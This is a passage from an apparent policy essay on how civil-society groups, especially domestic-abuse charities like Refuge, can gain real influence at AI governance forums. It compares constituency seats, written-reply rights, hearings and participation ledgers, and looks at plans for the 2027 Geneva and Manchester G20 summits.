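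The risk that governments will leave depends on which rights outsiders receive. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the crowded New Delhi summit, which is weak evidence that large numbers of outsiders don't by themselves drive governments away. The evidence is weak because the text contained no concrete commitments and outsiders had no set right to draft it. When the Council of Europe negotiated a binding convention, the United States reportedly asked for a closed drafting group. It signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it. A host therefore takes a much larger risk by offering outsiders votes on a binding text than by letting them comment on drafts.

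The Graduate Institute's commentary of August 2026 calls the choice between universality and efficiency a "false binary". It accepts that AI development will not pause for UN diplomacy and that quick decisions are essential to prevent loss of control, but it also holds that people with first-hand evidence of AI's effects need to be involved in regulating it. It proposes better conversations as the solution. At one plenary of the UN Dialogue, participants wrote feedback on sticky notes they found on their chairs and handed them in on the way out. The organisers could have collected the feedback digitally and shared the results during the session. At a side event on gender, the panellists noticed that the audience was mostly women who already agreed with them, which suggests that sessions should mix people with different views.

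These improvements are sensible and cheap, and they would make a large meeting more useful. They would help less in a negotiation where 30 governments must all accept one sentence, because any of them could still object after a well-run discussion. The commentary is right that the world needs both kinds of forum, but a government still has to decide which kind should handle the difficult questions.

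### What a seat costs the group

Refuge's specialist team received about 19 referrals a week in the year to March 2026. If one of its caseworkers spent two weeks preparing for and attending a summit, the team would receive about 37 new referrals in that time. A policy officer could go instead, but would know less about the cases. The calendar for 2027 already includes the UN Dialogue in New York in May, the Geneva summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in November, each with preparatory meetings. Latin American participants at a May 2026 workshop called this "summit proliferation" and described it as a governance problem in itself, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

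Short grants make the problem worse. Sam Ward of the Royal Voluntary Service, speaking alongside Andrew, described a "one-year hamster wheel of funding". A charity that doesn't know whether it can pay a specialist next year can hardly commit that specialist to a two-year negotiation. Companies and foreign ministries can, which gives them an advantage in long negotiations even when the rules treat everyone equally.

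Travel is another barrier, especially for groups outside Europe and North America. Participants in the May workshop said that visa refusals and fares kept away the organisations doing the most relevant work, and participants from the Global Majority called funding a prerequisite.

A group also risks its reputation. When a host prints a charity's name in the programme, readers may assume that the charity influenced the outcome. Before the New Delhi summit, Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies wrote in the Deccan Herald that "participation without power is performance." Velasco and colleagues similarly warn that a steering committee can be ineffective if its non-government members are only token participants. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, has used a steering committee.

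One way to detect tokenism is to check whether the text was already final when the group first saw it. If it was, the group was included for appearance's sake. A weak seat can still be worth taking if the rules may improve, as they did for the communities' representative on the Global Fund's board.

### When to stay outside

Representatives can have more influence by resigning than by staying. In October 2025, four women resigned from a panel of survivors advising on Britain's national inquiry into grooming gangs. Their complaints included secrecy and attempts to widen the inquiry's scope, which the government denied. Both remaining candidates to chair the inquiry withdrew within days. The resignations had an effect because the government needed survivors' support, even though other survivors chose to stay on the panel.

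Few AI forums depend on abuse charities to that extent. If a charity boycotted a summit with thousands of delegates, its absence might go unnoticed, and the host could invite a less critical one. Staying outside makes most sense when the text is already settled, when the organisers demand silence about the talks, or when the group has a better way to influence decisions. During the Grok scandal in January 2026, ministers and regulators could act within days, so a charity with one policy officer to spare would have wasted her time by sending her to a working group on summit themes.

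A group can also divide the work with others, as women delegates and outside activists did in Liberia's peace talks. Refuge, for example, could advise a sympathetic government's delegation and leave public criticism to an organisation that has no relationship with ministers to protect.

### Designs and the objections they answer

Constituency seats answer the objection about size because many organisations share one or two places. The organisations must choose who fills those places, which raises the problems of selection and funding disclosure discussed earlier. The Civil 20, the G20's official engagement group for civil society since 2013, shows how far a forum can condense the views of outside organisations. In 2025 it represented more than 3,000 organisations, whose 14 working groups contributed to a single declaration, according to SAnews' *Civil society delivers C20 Political Declaration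 to G20 Leaders* (2025). An organisation that represents an affected group can also lead the Civil 20. During Brazil's presidency, the group's chief representative was Gestos, which defends the rights of people living with HIV, according to the Brazilian government's *Social Participation*.

But the Civil 20 does not take part in the negotiation. CIVICUS Lens' *Diplomacy in troubled times* reports that the 2025 leaders' declaration aligned with engagement groups' recommendations on subjects including climate action and digital transformation, though governments may have wanted those passages anyway. The host can also remove the groups. For 2026, the United States cut most engagement groups from the process and barred South Africa, a member state, from taking part, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump's 2026 G20 Agenda*.

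An advisory body with a right to a written reply leaves the decision with governments, so it should worry them less than giving affected groups a vote. British law already gives the Domestic Abuse Commissioner a similar right. Public bodies and ministers must respond to the Commissioner's recommendations within 56 days. They may refuse, but they must give their reasons in writing, which journalists and members of parliament can then examine. A 56-day deadline would be too slow in the last week of a summit, but it would be practical in the year before.

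A right to propose agenda items lets constituencies raise subjects that the planning team did not think of. Organisers could receive hundreds of proposals, so they might allow each constituency two a year and promise to answer each proposal with reasons. A small charity could use the right at little cost, because it can write a page without sending anyone abroad. The host would still decide how many subjects the summit can cover.

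Separate tracks for frontier risks and present harms could keep one negotiation small and give other subjects a proper meeting. Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks, but their current design would not do both. The first track would cover advanced AI and might include 15 countries and the European Union, with no member from Africa or Latin America. The second would be broader but mainly about how advanced AI can serve the public. Velasco and colleagues doubt that general problems such as manipulated content belong at the summit, and would concentrate any political declaration on the first track. Sexual deepfakes would therefore have no obvious place in either track. A present-harms track would need its own text and ministers who attend it. Survivors' organisations would also need to see first-track drafts on image-generating models, since a frontier system can now cause both kinds of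 harm.

Hearings suit evidence that is sensitive for the witness. Before it starts writing, a drafting group can listen to two caseworkers in private for an afternoon and publish an account without names. This takes little time and keeps the witnesses anonymous. But witnesses at a hearing cannot correct a mistake that enters the draft a month later, so the group should also send them the relevant paragraph to check.

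Funding for travel, interpretation and staff time helps the groups use their seats, but it doesn't give them influence or solve any of the problems that added seats create for governments. The host or a common fund should pay, because a survivors' group that flies to Geneva at an AI company's expense will find it harder to criticise that company there.

### Keeping a record of influence

Participants often never learn what happened to their advice. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", a public-interest version of the change log that software developers keep. It links each contribution, such as a complaint or a workshop comment, to any resulting change in an AI system, and links that change to a test that people can rerun on later versions to check whether the problem has returned. The ledger also records how the organisers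 recruited participants, who acted as an intermediary, what the participants consented to and what they were paid.

A further part, "Capability Vouchers", would let authorised community representatives ask an organisation that had adopted the scheme to limit or pause a particular function. Another, "Participation Credits", would reward people financially when a test they contributed remains useful.

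Mushkani derived the ledger's design from the documents of four urban AI projects, including one in Montreal that produced more than 42,000 annotations on images of public spaces. The projects mostly described participation in narrative reports that didn't trace specific comments to specific changes. Mushkani checked that the data format works and planned an evaluation, but has not shown that the ledger increases anyone's influence.

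A summit could borrow the simplest part, a record of what happens to each request. Suppose a women's organisation asks in February for a definition of image abuse that covers a photograph of a woman without her headscarf. The organisers would number the request, link it to the relevant paragraph, and note in each new draft whether the wording had changed and why. Everyone could then see if the request was dropped in April. The record would not prove that the organisation had caused a change, because a government might have asked for the same thing. It would also need to protect survivors' names, since a complete public list of participants could help an abuser find one of them.

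The parts about testing fit a safety institute better. Its staff could turn a caseworker's report about an undressing tool into a test and run it on every new image model. A declaration can't be retested like this, but people can check whether its signatories did what they promised. Kapoor and Davies suggest extending India's social audits to AI. In a social audit of a public works scheme, villagers compare the official records with the work and wages they saw. Survivors' organisations could similarly report images through a company's complaints page and compare the response with the company's summit pledge. They wouldn't need a seat to do this, but the pledge would have to be specific enough to check.

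### Matching the design to the forum

| Type of forum | Main constraint | Designs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | Little time, and states can stay away | Agenda proposals months ahead; one or two shared delegates in the drafting group; funded travel |
| UN Dialogue | Thousands of participants and no negotiated text | Hearings beforehand; comments on the draft summary; a record of how the co-chairs used submissions |
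| Treaty or code-drafting body | Governments or companies must accept binding duties | Constituency seats with access to drafts; written replies; private bargaining with published drafts |
| Safety institute | Dangerous evidence | Paid advisers, with clearance where necessary; repeatable tests based on casework |
| Accord between a government and companies | Private talks and quick decisions | A short hearing before signature; audits of the promises afterwards |

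No row includes a vote for outside groups, because votes suit standing bodies such as the Global Fund's board better than they suit any of these forums.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland has said more about participation than most hosts had at this stage. At the May 2026 workshop, officials from the federal communications office (BAKOM) told more than 65 participants that the format and scope were still open. They wanted to involve people and companies from the Global South, avoid duplicating the UN Dialogue and give the summit series more continuity. In August, BAKOM announced that a "Road to Geneva" event series would include consultations open to civil society. The government has also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit and its outcomes.

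Participants in the May workshop asked for funded travel and help with visas, a formal role in setting the agenda, and an account of how the organisers used their contributions. They also wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) contains similar requests from the Zürich roundtable and 55 written submissions. Contributors wanted transparent rules for choosing topics and participants, and did not want a "closed club". Some proposed fast-track visas and payment for people from poorer countries.

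The 42 people at the roundtable included staff of Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and several universities, but nobody from a domestic-abuse organisation. This is unsurprising for a roundtable on Switzerland's strategy, and the written submissions did raise deepfakes. Still, most of the people who asked for an inclusive process already had access to officials.

In its August announcement, BAKOM promises consultations but not money for travel, replies to proposals or access to drafts. A "Road to Geneva" event on image abuse would be a useful place to prepare a proposal, but its organisers could not make the summit consider it unless Switzerland added a duty to reply. The summit is due in June 2027, so Switzerland still has time to add one.

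### Plans for Manchester

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister presented Britain as an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. That role gives him a reason to keep the compact acceptable to a White House that opposes global governance.

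On 30 November, Burnham called for agreement on four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". He also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which is the argument for leaving representation to governments. He evidently thinks this is compatible with consulting company leaders, since he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

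Neither his announcement nor the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) mentions a role for charities or affected communities. The Cabinet Office expects world leaders and thousands of diplomats and delegates from international organisations to attend on 27 and 28 November. The guardrail on independent checks could give outsiders some work, but a government might take "experts" to mean only computer scientists.

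Britain has useful precedents. Bond, a network of British development charities, coordinated the civil-society group during Britain's 2021 G7 presidency (Bond, *G7 2021 and civil society*). The group held its own summit that April, before the leaders met. Britain could restore the G20 engagement groups that the United States cut. Civil Society (2026) reported in July that the government is also developing a model for including participation and "lived experience" across its work, though not specifically for AI.

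Any such group would need to start soon. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain's presidency begins only after that meeting. Negotiators will also have to decide what "bad actors" means. They could limit the term to terrorists and hostile states, or include a man who uses an undressing app on a photograph of his former wife. Refuge could raise that question with British officials while the wording is still open.
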